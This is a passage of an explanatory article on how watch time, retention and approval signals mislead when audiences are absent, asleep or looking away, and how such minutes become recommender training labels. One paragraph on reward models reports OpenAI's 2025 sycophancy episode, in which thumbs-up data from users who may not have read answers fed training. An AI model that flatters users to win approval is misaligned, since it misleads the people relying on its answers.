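# Engagement signals from inattentive audiences: what watch time, retention and approval measure when people are not paying attention

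## What engagement signals record and how inattention enters

Engagement signals are the records an online service keeps of what people do with it, such as how long a video played, whether a subscriber stayed or which button somebody pressed. Companies treat these records as evidence of what people value and use them to choose what to recommend, compare two versions of a product and train chatbots. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008) built a television recommender entirely from the viewing logs of about 300,000 set-top boxes and listed the ways such logs can mislead. A log records which channel a set was on at a given time, they wrote, but "the viewer might be asleep".

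A set-top box sends the same record whether the living room is crowded or empty. It keeps counting minutes while people sleep, cook or scroll through something else, so a company that treats those minutes as a sign of enthusiasm will sometimes be wrong. The error depends on the kind of record, so this section starts by defining the terms.

### The basic terms

Implicit feedback is behaviour from which a service infers preferences. For example, someone who buys many books by one author probably likes that author. Explicit feedback is a judgement the person gives deliberately, such as four stars for a film or an answer to a satisfaction survey. Implicit feedback can be deliberate too. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 active users of social media platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, and found that many of them deliberately skipped or clicked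 on posts to steer what the app would show them next.

Services rely on implicit feedback mainly because explicit feedback is scarce, whereas behaviour leaves a record every time. Nichols (1997), in *Implicit Rating and Filtering*, explained that rating takes effort and mostly benefits other users, so people have a reason to go on reading and stop rating. Recent figures support his account. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, report that the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou attaches a questionnaire to about 0.5% of video views and that users click on fewer than 2% of those questionnaires. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a Google coding assistant through roughly 36,000 turns of conversation and found a thumbs-up or thumbs-down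 on about 200 of those turns.

Watch time is the number of minutes a video player records as played, whether or not anyone was watching. A 40-minute lecture that plays to the end in an empty kitchen adds 40 minutes of watch time. YouTube defines it for video makers as the time viewers have watched, which assumes someone was watching.

Retention is whether a user returns, or a subscriber stays, over a set period. For example, someone who used a language app in March opens it again in April, or a household's streaming plan renews for another month. (Older papers use the word differently. In *Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems*, Oard and Kim (1998) use it to mean saving or printing a document.) Video services also draw an audience retention curve, which plots the share of viewers still playing at each moment of a video. According to YouTube's help page *Measure key moments for audience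 retention*, a flat stretch of the curve means viewers are watching that part from start to finish, but the curve will also be flat if viewers have fallen asleep with the video playing.

An approval signal is a recorded yes, such as a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer, a vote for one of two answers, an accepted code suggestion, or a click on "allow" in a permission prompt.

A label is the value a learning system tries to predict for an example. If the training data pair a certain viewer and a certain cooking video with "11 minutes", then 11 minutes is the label, and the system learns to find videos that would play for as long. Some labels are cruder. *Leveraging User Engagement Signals For Entity Labeling in a Virtual Assistant* (2019) describes a voice assistant whose developers labelled a music request a success if the song played for more than 30 seconds. Human graders judged the vast majority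 of such requests successful, which gave the developers some basis for the cut-off. But once the song has played for more than 30 seconds, the label is the same whether or not anyone is still listening.

A reward model learns to predict human approval, and developers use its scores to train another model. Usually, people choose between pairs of outputs, the reward model learns scores that fit their choices, and the second model learns to produce high-scoring outputs without drifting too far from where it started. Developers can also use everyday clicks in this process. OpenAI (2025) reported in *Expanding on sycophancy* that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Approval that someone gave without reading an answer can therefore influence the answers other users receive.

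### Event, state and value

Suppose a two-hour documentary plays to its end on a bedroom television. The event is that the file played for two hours. The viewer's state is a separate fact, since she may have been paying attention, distracted by her phone, out of the room or asleep. The value to her, meaning what she got out of the evening, is a third fact.

Services log events but want to know how much people valued what they watched. They usually infer that if a film stayed on, the viewer was watching it, and that if she was watching it, she liked it. Either inference can be wrong. In *Mend the Measurement Gap*, Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), writing about YouTube Shorts, point out that the same behaviour can come from real enjoyment, passive consumption or inattention. A short watch is no easier to interpret, because the viewer may have disliked the video, got what she needed in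 five seconds, or been looking for something else.

People can pay attention to something without getting value from it. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) gives the examples of a reply written in anger and a video watched out of temptation. No camera or attention check would catch these cases, because the person was paying attention.

People can also get value from something without paying attention to it. In background use, which is common, people deliberately play something for company, work or sleep without attending to it closely. In *The art of sleep*, Buus, Genovese and Jespersen (2025) surveyed 1,195 Danish adults, matched to the population by age and sex, about what they do to improve their sleep. At least once or twice a month, 34% watched television or streaming for that purpose, 21% listened to podcasts and 20% listened to music. About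 15% used television or streaming this way every day or almost every day.

Many such users are pleased with the result. *Viewing Trends and Users' Perceptions of the Effect of Sleep-Aiding Music* (2020) sorted 4,023 viewer comments on YouTube sleep-music videos and found that about 70% suggested the music had helped. Some commenters were delighted to have dropped off within minutes. (This is no success rate. People whom the music failed had less reason to come back and write.)

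A listener who plays an eight-hour recording to fall asleep, and does so in ten minutes, got what they wanted. Those ten minutes are some evidence that the recording suits them, and choosing it again the next night is better evidence. The remaining seven hours and fifty minutes are no evidence about the content, because the player would have logged them for any file that was long enough and didn't wake the listener.

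A service can misjudge background use by counting the whole night as strong interest in the recording, or by discarding the session as worthless because nobody was paying attention. Discarding it would also be odd commercially, since people pay for background play. YouTube includes background viewing in its Premium Lite subscription, and it divides subscription revenue among video makers partly by members' watch time.

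### What the service records when a person does nothing

Inattention mostly shows up as inaction, so its effect on a record depends on what the service logs when the user does nothing.

A default-yes signal records a positive when the person does nothing. Watch time under autoplay is the standard example. *EmoTrack* (2026) describes how YouTube automatically plays the next video if the user does nothing, so a viewer who has fallen asleep keeps adding watch time all night. When people are not paying attention, default-yes signals produce false positives, recording interest where there was none.

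A default-no signal records a positive only when the person acts, as with a like, a reply or a copied paragraph, so inattention produces false negatives. For example, a viewer who enjoyed a film but was washing dishes when it ended leaves no like. Hu and colleagues warned against treating such silence as dislike, since a person may not have watched a programme because she had never heard of it or was not at home. Chang and colleagues likewise exclude missing sparse feedback from their training calculation instead of counting it as a no.

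This idea predates autoplay. Oard and Kim observed that when an email system keeps every message by default, deleting one may be evidence that the user values it less than the rest. Keeping a message takes no decision, so it is much weaker evidence of how much the user values it.

| Signal | If the person does nothing | Kind | Error that inattention causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch time under autoplay | Minutes keep accumulating | Default-yes | A sleeper counts as a viewer |
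| A video view that starts at the first frame | An autoplaying preview adds a view | Default-yes | Pausing near a thumbnail counts as viewing |
| A song that plays past 30 seconds | The request becomes a success | Default-yes | Music in an empty room counts as a good choice |
| A renewing subscription | The subscriber stays on the books | Default-yes | A forgotten plan counts as loyalty |
| A return visit | No visit appears | Default-no | A satisfied user who forgets the app counts as lost |
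| A like or thumbs-up | No like appears | Default-no | A contented viewer looks indifferent |
| Text copied from an answer | No copy appears | Default-no | A useful answer looks unused |
| A survey answer | No answer appears | Default-no | A strong opinion goes unrecorded |

Retention appears on both sides of this table because users have to act to make a return visit, while a subscription can renew without any action. If two companies both report "90% retention", one may be counting users who came back and the other subscribers who didn't cancel.

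The sorting also depends on how a service works, which a company can change quickly. Watch time is much closer to default-no on a player that stops after each episode and waits for a button press. In the other direction, YouTube (2026) announced that from 24 August 2026 a view counts from the first frame, even when a video starts by itself on the home page or under a resting cursor. YouTube keeps the older, stricter count as the "engaged view", which requires a click or some seconds of continued play. This excludes the briefest accidental views but can still include a preview that keeps playing with nobody watching. YouTube added that its recommendations had not changed and that most of its analytics still use engaged views.

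Default-no signals guard against absence much better than against carelessness. A person can press "allow" or "thumbs-up" without having read a word, which produces a false positive even though the signal required an act. Still, practitioners at the workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reported that high-effort acts, such as longer comments and bookmarks, tend to be more useful for long-term user retention than low-effort ones. If such acts were plentiful, services could rely on them and inattention would be a minor problem.

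### From clicks to watch time

Most recommenders optimise some form of engagement at their core, according to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022). The form has changed over the years, and YouTube's change is among the better documented. Business Insider reports that in early 2011 YouTube's recommendation team prioritised views above everything else and set a learning algorithm to maximise clicks. Views surged, and the team came to think it had built a monster.

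People click on things they turn out not to want. YouTube's 2021 history, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon footage who keeps clicking on promising thumbnails and finding somebody in a bedroom talking about the match. Each of those clicks counted as a success. News sites have the same problem with headlines. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation* (2020) cites a finding that more than half of clicks on news did not reflect readers' preferences.

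YouTube added watch time to its recommendations in 2012. Views fell by 20% immediately, but YouTube says more users came back in the long run. Meyerson explained the change in *YouTube Now*, a company post of 6 September 2012, writing that when viewers watch more, it "signals to us that they're happier" with what they have found. He also cited more engaged audiences for video makers and more revenue as benefits. A month later, YouTube extended the measure to search, according to Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*.

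YouTube's decision to give more weight to watch time made sense as a remedy for misleading thumbnails. It reduced the errors they caused, because a deceived viewer leaves and the minutes stop. But the remedy assumes that viewers are paying enough attention to leave. A click is a default-no signal, recorded only when someone acts, so its false positives came from people attentive enough to be fooled by a picture. Watch time under autoplay is a default-yes signal that accumulates until someone stops it, so its false positives come from people who aren't paying attention at all.

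YouTube has since acknowledged, in its 2021 history, that "not all watchtime is equal". It described surveys in which only videos rated four or five stars count towards "valued watchtime", and a model that predicts the answers of viewers who were not asked or did not reply. In September 2026 Todd Beaupré, who directs growth and discovery at YouTube, said in an interview reported by PPC Land (2026) that no metric alone is a good indicator of value. He added that time spent may matter more on a television, and likes more on a phone, where pressing the button is easier. That is a sensible response to missing likes, but it also puts more weight on minutes from the device that Hu and colleagues pictured running in front of someone asleep.

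### Noisy signals and corrupted ones

An engineer might accept everything so far and shrug. All measurements contain errors, and a service with a billion users can average them out.

More data can sometimes correct for inattention. If people dozed off equally often during everything, sleep would inflate the minutes of every programme by about the same proportion, and with enough viewers the ranking would come out right. Such a feedback channel is noisy. It becomes corrupted when the size or direction of the error depends on the item or on what the system chooses to show. People presumably sleep through more rain recordings than chess lessons, so further data on rain recordings will only make a wrong estimate more precise. A recommender that maximises minutes will then tend to promote whatever people sleep through, even though nobody intended it.

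Video length has a comparable effect even when viewers are wide awake. Raw watch time favours long videos because there is more to play, while the share of a video watched favours short ones. Chang and colleagues warn that optimising raw engagement under these conditions can amplify measurement faults instead of improving what users get.

An early example of inattention in engagement data comes from broadcast television. Hu and colleagues saw many cases of a single channel staying on for hours. They reasoned that the viewer had probably chosen the first programme, but that the later ones gained minutes because nobody had switched off the set, so they gave those later programmes less weight. Without a correction like this, a programme could appear to have a devoted audience simply because it followed a popular one late in the evening.

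## How much recorded viewing and listening has no one attending

Services log some minutes when the screen is off, the room is empty, or the viewer is asleep or answering messages. A method that detects one of these cases tends to miss the others, which largely explains why estimates of how much television advertising goes unwatched range from about 5% to more than 90%.

Most of the measurements concern advertisements, because advertisers pay for each showing and want to know whether anyone sees it. People get up to make tea during the break, so absence rates from advertisements probably overstate how often people miss the film itself. A switched-off screen, however, hides the film as well as the advertisements.

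### Screens that are off

GroupM, which buys advertising for brands, and iSpot, which measures it, found that 8% to 10% of streamed advertising impressions went to a television that was off, according to the industry news site TV Technology. An impression is one delivery of an advertisement. The companies examined hundreds of millions of impressions across 20 million smart TVs between January and June 2021. They checked the delivery records against data from software inside the sets that recognised what was on the screen.

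The rate varied widely by device. It was 17% on streaming sticks, dongles and games consoles, and generally lower on consoles than on sticks, but practically zero on apps built into the television. Built-in apps carried about half of all viewing, so the average is roughly 8.5%, which fits the overall figure.

A streaming stick is a small computer that plugs into the television's HDMI port. When someone turns the television off, the set does not always send the stick a signal, according to GroupM's explanation in the trade publication VideoWeek. The marketing publication WARC reports that the stick then keeps playing the show and the advertisements unless the viewer has exited or paused the app. A built-in app stops when the television is turned off because it runs on the television itself.

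So the error affects watch time as well as advertising. If someone turns off the television and goes to bed, a drama can keep running on the streaming stick, and the streaming service will log the episodes as played. The overcount for a single publisher ranged from 2.5% to 15%, depending on the mix of television, device and app. A publisher whose mix produces a high overcount could therefore appear to hold its audience better than a rival when the only difference was how viewers' devices were connected to their televisions.

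Both companies had a commercial interest in the result. Lafayette, in *GroupM, iSpot Study Finds $1 Billion in CTV Ads Being Counted*, reports that iSpot was developing a product to detect such play and that GroupM would have exclusive access to it. ("CTV" is connected television, which arrives over the internet.) GroupM, as a buyer of advertising, also gains if sellers have to count fewer impressions. The advertising arm of the television maker LG said the problem did not surprise it, but LG sells advertising through built-in apps, which did very well in the study.

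The sample also covered only advertisements bought through automated channels and only one make of television, which eMarketer's *Advertisers are losing $1 billion on CTV ads* identifies as Vizio. The mechanism is plausible and would produce the near-zero rate found on built-in apps. The exact percentages are less certain for other makes, and they describe devices from 2021. Prompts asking whether anyone was still watching were already widespread by then and had not solved the problem.

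iTnews' *A billion dollars worth of connected TV ads wasted* reports that DoubleVerify, which also sells measurement, found in the same period that a quarter of the major connected-television environments kept serving content after the set was turned off. This sounds worse than it is, because the figure is a share of environments rather than of viewing, and those environments keep playing only when someone turns off the set without closing the app.

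### Empty rooms

A television may be on with no one in the room. The people meter is the traditional instrument for detecting this. Syn (2002), in *Patterns of Viewing Behaviour during Advertisement Breaks in Different Television Programmes*, explains that members of a panel household press a button on a remote control when they enter or leave the viewing room. The meter detects the channel automatically but relies on people to report their own presence, and someone who leaves for three minutes may not press the button.

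People meters produce the low estimates. Syn describes Danaher's 1995 analysis of 325 advertising breaks on New Zealand television, which found that the audience during a break averaged about 95% of the programme's audience. The figure was 101.4% for quiz and game shows and 89.6% for films. Danaher concluded that people did little to avoid advertisements. Syn also cites other researchers who put avoidance at 31% or 32%.

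Part of the disagreement is about what an audience is. *The television audience examined*, a critique of American ratings, objects that they depend on whether people consider themselves to be "watching", so two people doing the same thing may count differently. It considers counting everyone in the room with the set on, which is easier to apply but includes plenty of people whom nobody would call viewers. A small American study from 1995 tracked faces in people-meter homes and found that 95% of the people in the room for the programme were also there for the commercials. According to Syn, they were also talking, reading, doing chores and sleeping.

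In *How Viewer Tuning, Presence, and Attention Respond to Ad Content*, McGranaghan, Liaukonyte and Wilbur (2022) tracked viewers with cameras instead of buttons. The data came from TVision, an audience measurement company, which had put cameras on the main television in 1,155 households that consented and were paid. The software examined five or six frames a second and kept no images. The study covered about four million ad exposures on the four big American broadcast networks between July 2016 and June 2017.

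They separated tuning, presence and attention, which a viewing log combines. Tuning means the television is on the channel carrying the advertisement, which the system establishes by matching the sound to a database. Presence means the software detects and recognises a particular viewer in the room. Attention means the viewer's eyes are open and on the screen, with gaze direction inferred from head position.

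The rates also depend on which advertisements go into the calculation. McGranaghan and colleagues count only breaks in which the viewer is present for at least two seconds of the first advertisement. In those breaks, each advertisement that plays on the viewer's television for at least two seconds is an opportunity to see, and it is also an exposure if the viewer is present for at least two seconds of it. If a break has seven advertisements and the viewer leaves the room halfway through the second and stays away, she has had seven opportunities and two exposures.

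| Share of advertising seconds for the average viewer | During all opportunities | During exposures only |
|---|---|---|
| Television tuned to the channel | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Viewer present in the room | 54.6% | 85.3% |
| Viewer's eyes on the screen | 7.7% | 11.7% |

The average viewer was in the room for little more than half of the seconds in the top row, but a company that logged only the channel would see just that row and conclude that nearly everyone had stayed.

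In 29.8% of opportunities to see a television advertisement, the viewer was not present for even two seconds. This is the source of the best-known claim from this work, that 30% of television advertisements play to empty rooms. In the researchers' later talk, summarised in MSI's *Watching People Watch TV* (2023), the figure was one in three. "Empty rooms" is too strong, because the calculation treats each viewer separately and the researchers did not study people watching together. If a couple are watching and one goes to the kitchen, that absence counts even though the other is still on the sofa.

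The 30% figure covers only breaks that began with a viewer present, so it excludes televisions that were already playing to an empty room. It is therefore a good estimate of how often someone who was watching misses an advertisement altogether, but a poor estimate of how often a running television has nobody in front of it.

*Not everyone watches TV advertising*, from the university's news service UDaily, reported that viewers were four times more likely to leave the room than to change the channel. This roughly follows from the table, where the average viewer was absent for 14.7% of the advertising seconds during exposures, while the set was tuned elsewhere for 3.8%. An ordinary viewing log would record only the channel change, so the company that keeps it can't see most of the absences.

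The inattention that viewing records miss also varies with age. McGranaghan and colleagues found that older viewers tended to avoid advertisements by changing channel, while younger viewers tended to leave the room or look away. Using channel changes to measure dislike will therefore capture more of older viewers' dislike than younger viewers'.

### Eyes elsewhere

Even when viewers were present for an advertisement, they looked at the screen for only 11.7% of its duration. Regular viewers in the sample were exposed to 8.9 minutes of these advertisements a day and looked at 1.1 minutes of them.

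Viewers may still have been paying attention for some of the remaining time. As McGranaghan and colleagues acknowledge, a person can follow the sound while looking away, or stare at the screen while thinking about something else. Blinking and small head movements also lower the score of somebody who is concentrating. The camera measures looking, which is a reasonable stand-in for attention to a football match, but a bad one for attention to a news bulletin that somebody hears while ironing, and no use for music and podcasts.

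The researchers also checked whether looking was linked to what people did next, using the 180 national advertisements shown during two American football playoff games on 22 January 2017. For each advertisement, they compared Google searches for the brand in the two minutes before it with searches in the minute it ran and the minute after. The number of viewers whose sets were tuned, whether or not they were in the room, did not reliably predict the rise in searches. The number of viewers who were exposed predicted it better, and attention explained the most variation. Attention still predicted the rise after the researchers allowed for the quarter-hour in which the advertisement ran.

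Removing absent viewers made the count more informative, which suggests that including them is not harmless. But the test covered only two games, and searching for a brand does not show that a viewer was glad to have seen its advertisement.

The effect of content is less clear. Viewers were more likely to change the channel or leave the room during advertisements for prescription drugs, especially when the illness was common or severe. During advertisements for entertainment and games, they tended to stay on the channel but watched much less attentively than that would suggest, perhaps because the advertisements prompted them to use their phones. Yet product category explained only 0.1% of the variation in attention. The viewer's identity explained far more, and 53 times as much as age and gender combined.

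Syn found much larger differences between programmes. She filmed 14 families at home for eight days and recorded what viewers were doing every three seconds during 6,017 advertisements. Viewers were in the room for 78% of the time. They spent 14% of the total time only looking at the screen, 11% looking while doing something else, and about 52% in the room without looking. Including the time they were out of the room, viewers were not looking at the screen for roughly three-quarters of the break.

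The share of eyes on the screen during breaks was eight times as large for some programmes as for others. Genre explained little of this difference, because programmes within the same genre also varied widely. A sample of fourteen families is too small to show how large such differences are in general. But if they are close to this size, two programmes with the same rating may have had very different numbers of people watching the screen, and a single discount for inattention would not correct either rating.

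People in the room looked at the screen about a third of the time in Syn's families and about 14% of the time in the later American study's TVision homes, where viewers were in the room for 85.3% of the seconds and watched 11.7%. This difference does not establish that attention has collapsed, because Syn coded video recordings, TVision used software that inferred gaze from the head, and the two samples have little in common. McGranaghan and colleagues presume that phones and tablets account for much of the looking away, but they had no means of measuring this.

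### Whole evenings on camera

To measure how often a television is on with nobody in front of it, researchers have to record whole evenings, including the programmes, and they have done so since the early 1960s. According to Syn, Allen used the Dynascope, a device that photographed the family's viewing area at intervals, in 95 homes in Oklahoma and Kansas. People ignored the set for 25% to 50% of the time it was on, depending on the programme.

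*What The Secret TV Cameras Saw* (1966), an article in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, appears to describe the same research. It reported a lecture by Robert Silvey, head of audience research at the BBC, about 6,000 hours of recordings from cameras in 95 American homes. Nobody was watching for 19% of the time that the sets were on. When viewers were within range of the camera, they spent 25% of the time on other activities, including fighting and making love.

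The largest of the home studies followed 99 American families in the 1980s. According to the grant record on Grantome, one camera recorded the room and another recorded the screen whenever the television was on. *Television viewing at home* reports results from 4,672 hours of recordings of 460 people. There were no viewers in the room for 14.7% of the time the television was on. Visual attention rose steeply through the preschool years, levelled off at about 70% among schoolchildren and declined in adulthood.

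Every family in that project had a child of about five, so the sample does not represent the general population. Small children wander off and their parents go after them, which may have raised the figure. But the result is reasonably close to the 19% from two decades earlier, which is some evidence that neither figure is an anomaly.

A British study found a much higher share. Gunter, Furnham and Lineton analysed 230 hours of recordings from nine London households and found, according to Syn's summary, that nobody was present for about half of the time the television was on. With so few homes, one or two families who never switched off the set could produce that figure. The study is useful mainly as a reminder that such families exist and that a recommender may be trained on their logs.

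Some of the people missing from these recordings will have been listening from the next room. The cameras count this as an empty room, so their figures estimate absence from the screen and are only a rough guide to how much plays with no one watching or listening.

### Streaming and short video today

The home recordings predate streaming, and the dead-screen study did not measure who was in front of the sets that were on. Combining them gives a crude estimate for television streaming. If 17% of play on sticks and consoles happens while the TV is off, and nobody is in the room for 14.7% of the rest, then about 29% of the recorded minutes on those devices have no audience. The figure would be about 15% for built-in apps and around 22% for the 2021 mix of the two.

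Each step in that calculation is open to objection. The dead-screen rate is a share of advertisements, and the share of minutes may differ. The empty-room rate comes from broadcast television, which continued for as long as the set was on, whereas a streaming series ends and an app may pause until someone confirms they are watching. Those differences could make the true figure lower. But the calculation leaves out people in the room who are asleep or looking at a phone, so the share of minutes without an attentive viewer could be much higher.

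Viewing during sleep is particularly hard to add to the total. In the Danish survey by Buus and colleagues, about 15% of respondents reported using television or streaming as a sleep aid daily or almost daily, but the logs count minutes, not people. Suppose the average adult streams for two hours a day while awake, and these 15% leave the player running after they fall asleep. If it runs for one more hour, about 7% of all minutes are played to sleepers. If it runs for six, the share is about 31%. The estimate depends more on the running time, which is an invented assumption, than on the survey result.

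Unattended play happens differently with short video on a phone. The app and the screen are on the same device, so video should rarely play with the screen off unless the user has chosen to listen that way. The phone is also usually in someone's hand. But many short-video apps repeat a clip until the user swipes, so if the user puts the phone down to answer the door, that clip collects all the extra watch time. Automatic scrolling would spread it over later clips. Rates measured on a television that a family watches from across the room can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

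The platforms could narrow these ranges considerably. From their logs, they can tell how long a player ran after the last button press, what time of night it was and whether the viewer returned the next day to an episode recorded as finished. They still could not tell whether a viewer who pressed nothing was absorbed or asleep. But if a service published the share of its watch time that came more than two hours after anyone last touched the controls, the sleep calculation could use that measured figure instead of an invented one.

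## Watch time as a training label

Before a recommender learns from watch time, a player reports events, a service adds them up into minutes, and the minutes become labels. Each step can introduce time when nobody was watching, and some steps discard the details that would have shown that nobody was watching.

### From the player to the model

Suppose a viewer starts a 40-minute travel film on her tablet at 10:30 pm and falls asleep halfway through. Autoplay then runs four half-hour videos, and playback stops at 1:10 am.

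The player first reports play events, which typically include the account, the video, the time and the playback position. This log has five starts, but the viewer caused only the first. Some logs don't record this difference. *Project Qualia* (2026) describes a model trained on listening histories from Last.fm, a site that collects them from people's music players. The data have no field for what started a track, and autoplayed songs follow one another at the same intervals as chosen ones, so the share of autoplay in such data is impossible to estimate.

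The service then adds up the minutes and gets 160, of which the viewer watched 20. The events include the time of the last touch on the tablet, 10:30, but the total doesn't, so the service has to make any correction based on that touch before it adds up the minutes.

The minutes then become labels. If the model predicts minutes, the five labels are 40, 30, 30, 30 and 30. If it predicts the share of each video that played, all five are 100%. *MusicRec* (2026) calculates a similar completion measure for songs by dividing the time until the next track by the song's length and capping the result at 1. It treats higher values as stronger engagement. On a playlist that runs all night, almost every song scores 1. A listener who is awake and skips through songs to find a particular one produces much lower scores.

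Finally, the training loss uses the labels to measure how wrong the model's predictions are. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss, and examples with more weight affect the result more. The four videos that played while the viewer slept therefore influence what the model predicts for other people.

They can also influence what the same viewer sees the next day, because a recommender uses past viewing as both an input and a label. A YouTube guide lists watch and search history among the platform's recommendation signals. Autoplay makes this circular. The recommender chose the four videos, nobody stopped them, and the log now contains four apparent successes. *Project Qualia* raises a similar concern, that its model may have partly learned the streaming platforms' recommendation logic.

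### Weighting clicks by minutes

YouTube's 2016 ranking system is a well-documented example of watch time in a training loss. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes one model that selects candidate videos and a second that ranks them. The ranking model used logistic regression, which normally estimates the probability of a click. Each showing of a video was a training example, positive if the viewer clicked and negative otherwise. YouTube weighted positive examples by watch time and gave negative ones a weight of one.

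This turns a click predictor into a predictor of minutes. Consider a single video to which the model can give only one score. Weighted logistic regression settles on odds equal to the total weight of the positives divided by the total weight of the negatives:

odds = total minutes watched / number of showings without a click

If YouTube shows a video 1,000 times and 50 people click and watch for four minutes on average, the odds are 200 minutes watched divided by 950 showings without a click, or 0.21. The average watch time is 0.20 minutes per showing. The two are close because few showings lead to a click, so ranking by the odds is nearly the same as ranking by expected watch time.

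Suppose the video is an eight-hour recording of rain, and one of the 50 people falls asleep and lets it finish. The total rises to 676 minutes and the odds to 0.71. This one sleeper more than triples the score, whereas in a model trained on clicks alone she would count for one click in 50. In a real system the effect on this video would be weaker, because the model learns from many videos at once, but some of it would spread to similar videos. Capping the minutes counted from one play would help, but it would also reduce the contribution of someone who actually watched an eight-hour chess broadcast.

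Weighting clicks by viewing time is still "commonly employed", according to *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System* (2025), which proposes predicting viewing time directly instead. Direct prediction increased both viewing time and revenue in an A/B test. Short-video apps may have no clicks to weight, because each video starts automatically. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) describes watch-time prediction as a "production-critical component" of such apps. It attributes the longest watch times to rare events of high engagement, but a phone left playing on a table would also record a long watch time.

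Watch time is also used to test whether recommendations are good. *WatchLens* (2026) lists watch duration and abandonment among the primary indicators of quality in video recommendation. If unattended minutes are in both the training data and the test data, a model can improve its score by predicting those minutes better.

Large services rarely rank by watch time alone. *Explicit Uncertainty Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Kuaishou system that combines predicted watch time with other predictions, such as the chance of a like, on a platform with more than 300 million active users. Fortune reported in 2019 that YouTube was working on measures of "quality" and "responsible" videos. Beaupré, the YouTube director, has since said that the weight of each signal varies from person to person, according to PPC Land. Outsiders therefore can't calculate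 how much an hour of unattended playback changes YouTube's recommendations today.

### Separating preference from confidence

In 2008, Hu and colleagues tried to correct for unattended television using records of every channel change, which covered about 17,000 programmes over four weeks. For each viewer and programme, they calculated r, the number of times the viewer played the programme. Playing 70% of it gave an r of 0.7, and playing it twice gave 2.

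They did not treat r as a measure of liking. Someone's favourite film may play once, while a series she merely likes plays every week. So they split r into two quantities:

- Preference, p, is 1 if r is above zero and 0 otherwise.
- Confidence, c, is 1 + αr, where α controls how quickly confidence grows. They found that α = 40 worked well.

A programme that played once in full has a confidence of 41, while one that never played has a confidence of only 1 because not watching is weak evidence of dislike.

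The model describes each viewer and each programme by a list of numbers, x for the viewer and y for the programme. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get a predicted preference, x·y. Training minimises

the sum over all pairs of c(p − x·y)², plus a penalty on large values of x and y

The penalty makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. The confidence term weights an error about a programme that played once 41 times as heavily as the same error about one that never played.

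Hu and colleagues tested the model on the following week's viewing. For each viewer, they sorted all programmes from most to least recommended and recorded the positions of the programmes she played. The top of the list is 0%, and random guessing would average 50%. Sorting by popularity averaged 16.46%. With 100 numbers for each viewer and 100 for each programme, a model that predicted r directly averaged 13.40%. Predicting only preference gave 10.49%, and adding confidence improved this to 8.56%.

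Separating preference from confidence clearly helped predict what sets would be tuned to. It does less to account for inattention, since a programme that played to an empty room still gets a preference of 1. Only the confidence value can reflect doubt about whether the viewer liked the programme, and it rises every time the set stays on, even if nobody is watching.

Their lower weights for later shows on an unchanged channel, a correction for what they called the momentum effect, are meant to hold that confidence down. The t-th show after a channel change has its r multiplied by

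e^−(at − b) / (1 + e^−(at − b)), with a = 2 and b = 6

The first show keeps nearly all its weight, the third keeps half, and the fifth keeps about 2%.

How much this matters depends on the confidence formula. Some values of r in the log were very large, for example where a recorder had captured the same programme for many hours a day, so Hu and colleagues used a second formula in their experiments, c = 1 + α log(1 + r/ε), with ε = 0.00000001. The following figures come from applying both formulas, with α = 40, to programmes that played in full.

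| Show after a channel change | Weight on r | Confidence relative to first show, 1 + αr | Confidence relative to first show, logarithmic formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.98 | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 0.88 | 90% | 99% |
| Third | 0.50 | 52% | 96% |
| Fourth | 0.12 | 14% | 89% |
| Fifth | 0.02 | 4% | 78% |

The fifth show counts for almost nothing under the simple formula but keeps 78% of the first show's confidence under the logarithmic one, because with such a small ε the logarithm changes little between a fiftieth of a viewing and a whole one. If Hu and colleagues applied the two adjustments as the paper describes them, the momentum correction had much less effect than its weights suggest.

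Hu and colleagues write that a = 2 and b = 6 worked well in experiments, but they don't report results with and without the momentum weights. Their test data came from the same kind of tuning log, and they discarded test viewings of less than half a programme. If they applied the weights to the test data too, the fourth and later shows would have dropped out. If they didn't, shows that played all night would have stayed in. Either way, someone who slept through the first film counted as having watched it.

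The correction also counts shows rather than minutes of inactivity. A three-hour film gets a weight of 0.98 even if the viewer falls asleep after ten minutes, while the last of five quiz shows watched in a row on the same channel gets 0.02 even if the viewer watched them all eagerly. Hu and colleagues acknowledged at the end of the paper that their test measured how well a model predicts behaviour, and that finding out whether it helps people discover programmes would probably require user studies and surveys.

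### Correcting for video length

Much of the later work on watch-time labels deals with duration bias, the tendency of longer videos to get more watch time even from fully attentive viewers.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation*, tried to correct both duration bias and noisy watching, their term for the seconds a person spends deciding that she doesn't like a video. The term doesn't cover time spent asleep. In data from Kuaishou, even videos that users had marked as hated had some watch time, and the average was higher for longer videos.

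Their method, D2Co, treats the expected watch time w of a video as a mixture:

w = p × w₊ + (1 − p) × w₋

Here p is the probability that the user is interested, w₊ is the average watch time of interested users for videos of that length, and w₋ is the average for uninterested users. None of the three appears in the log, but when Zhao and colleagues plotted watch times for videos of a single length, they saw two humps, one for people who left early and one for people who stayed. For each video length, D2Co fits two bell curves to these humps and uses their centres to estimate w₋ and w₊. It then smooths the estimates across neighbouring lengths, giving more weight to lengths with more data.

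Rearranging the mixture gives the interest:

p = (w − w₋) / (w₊ − w₋)

Suppose uninterested users leave a 60-second video after 8 seconds on average, and interested users leave after 50. A user who watches for 29 seconds, halfway between the two averages, then gets an interest score of 0.5. Zhao and colleagues also tried replacing the watch times with exponentials to make the score less sensitive to errors in the two averages, and this version performed better.

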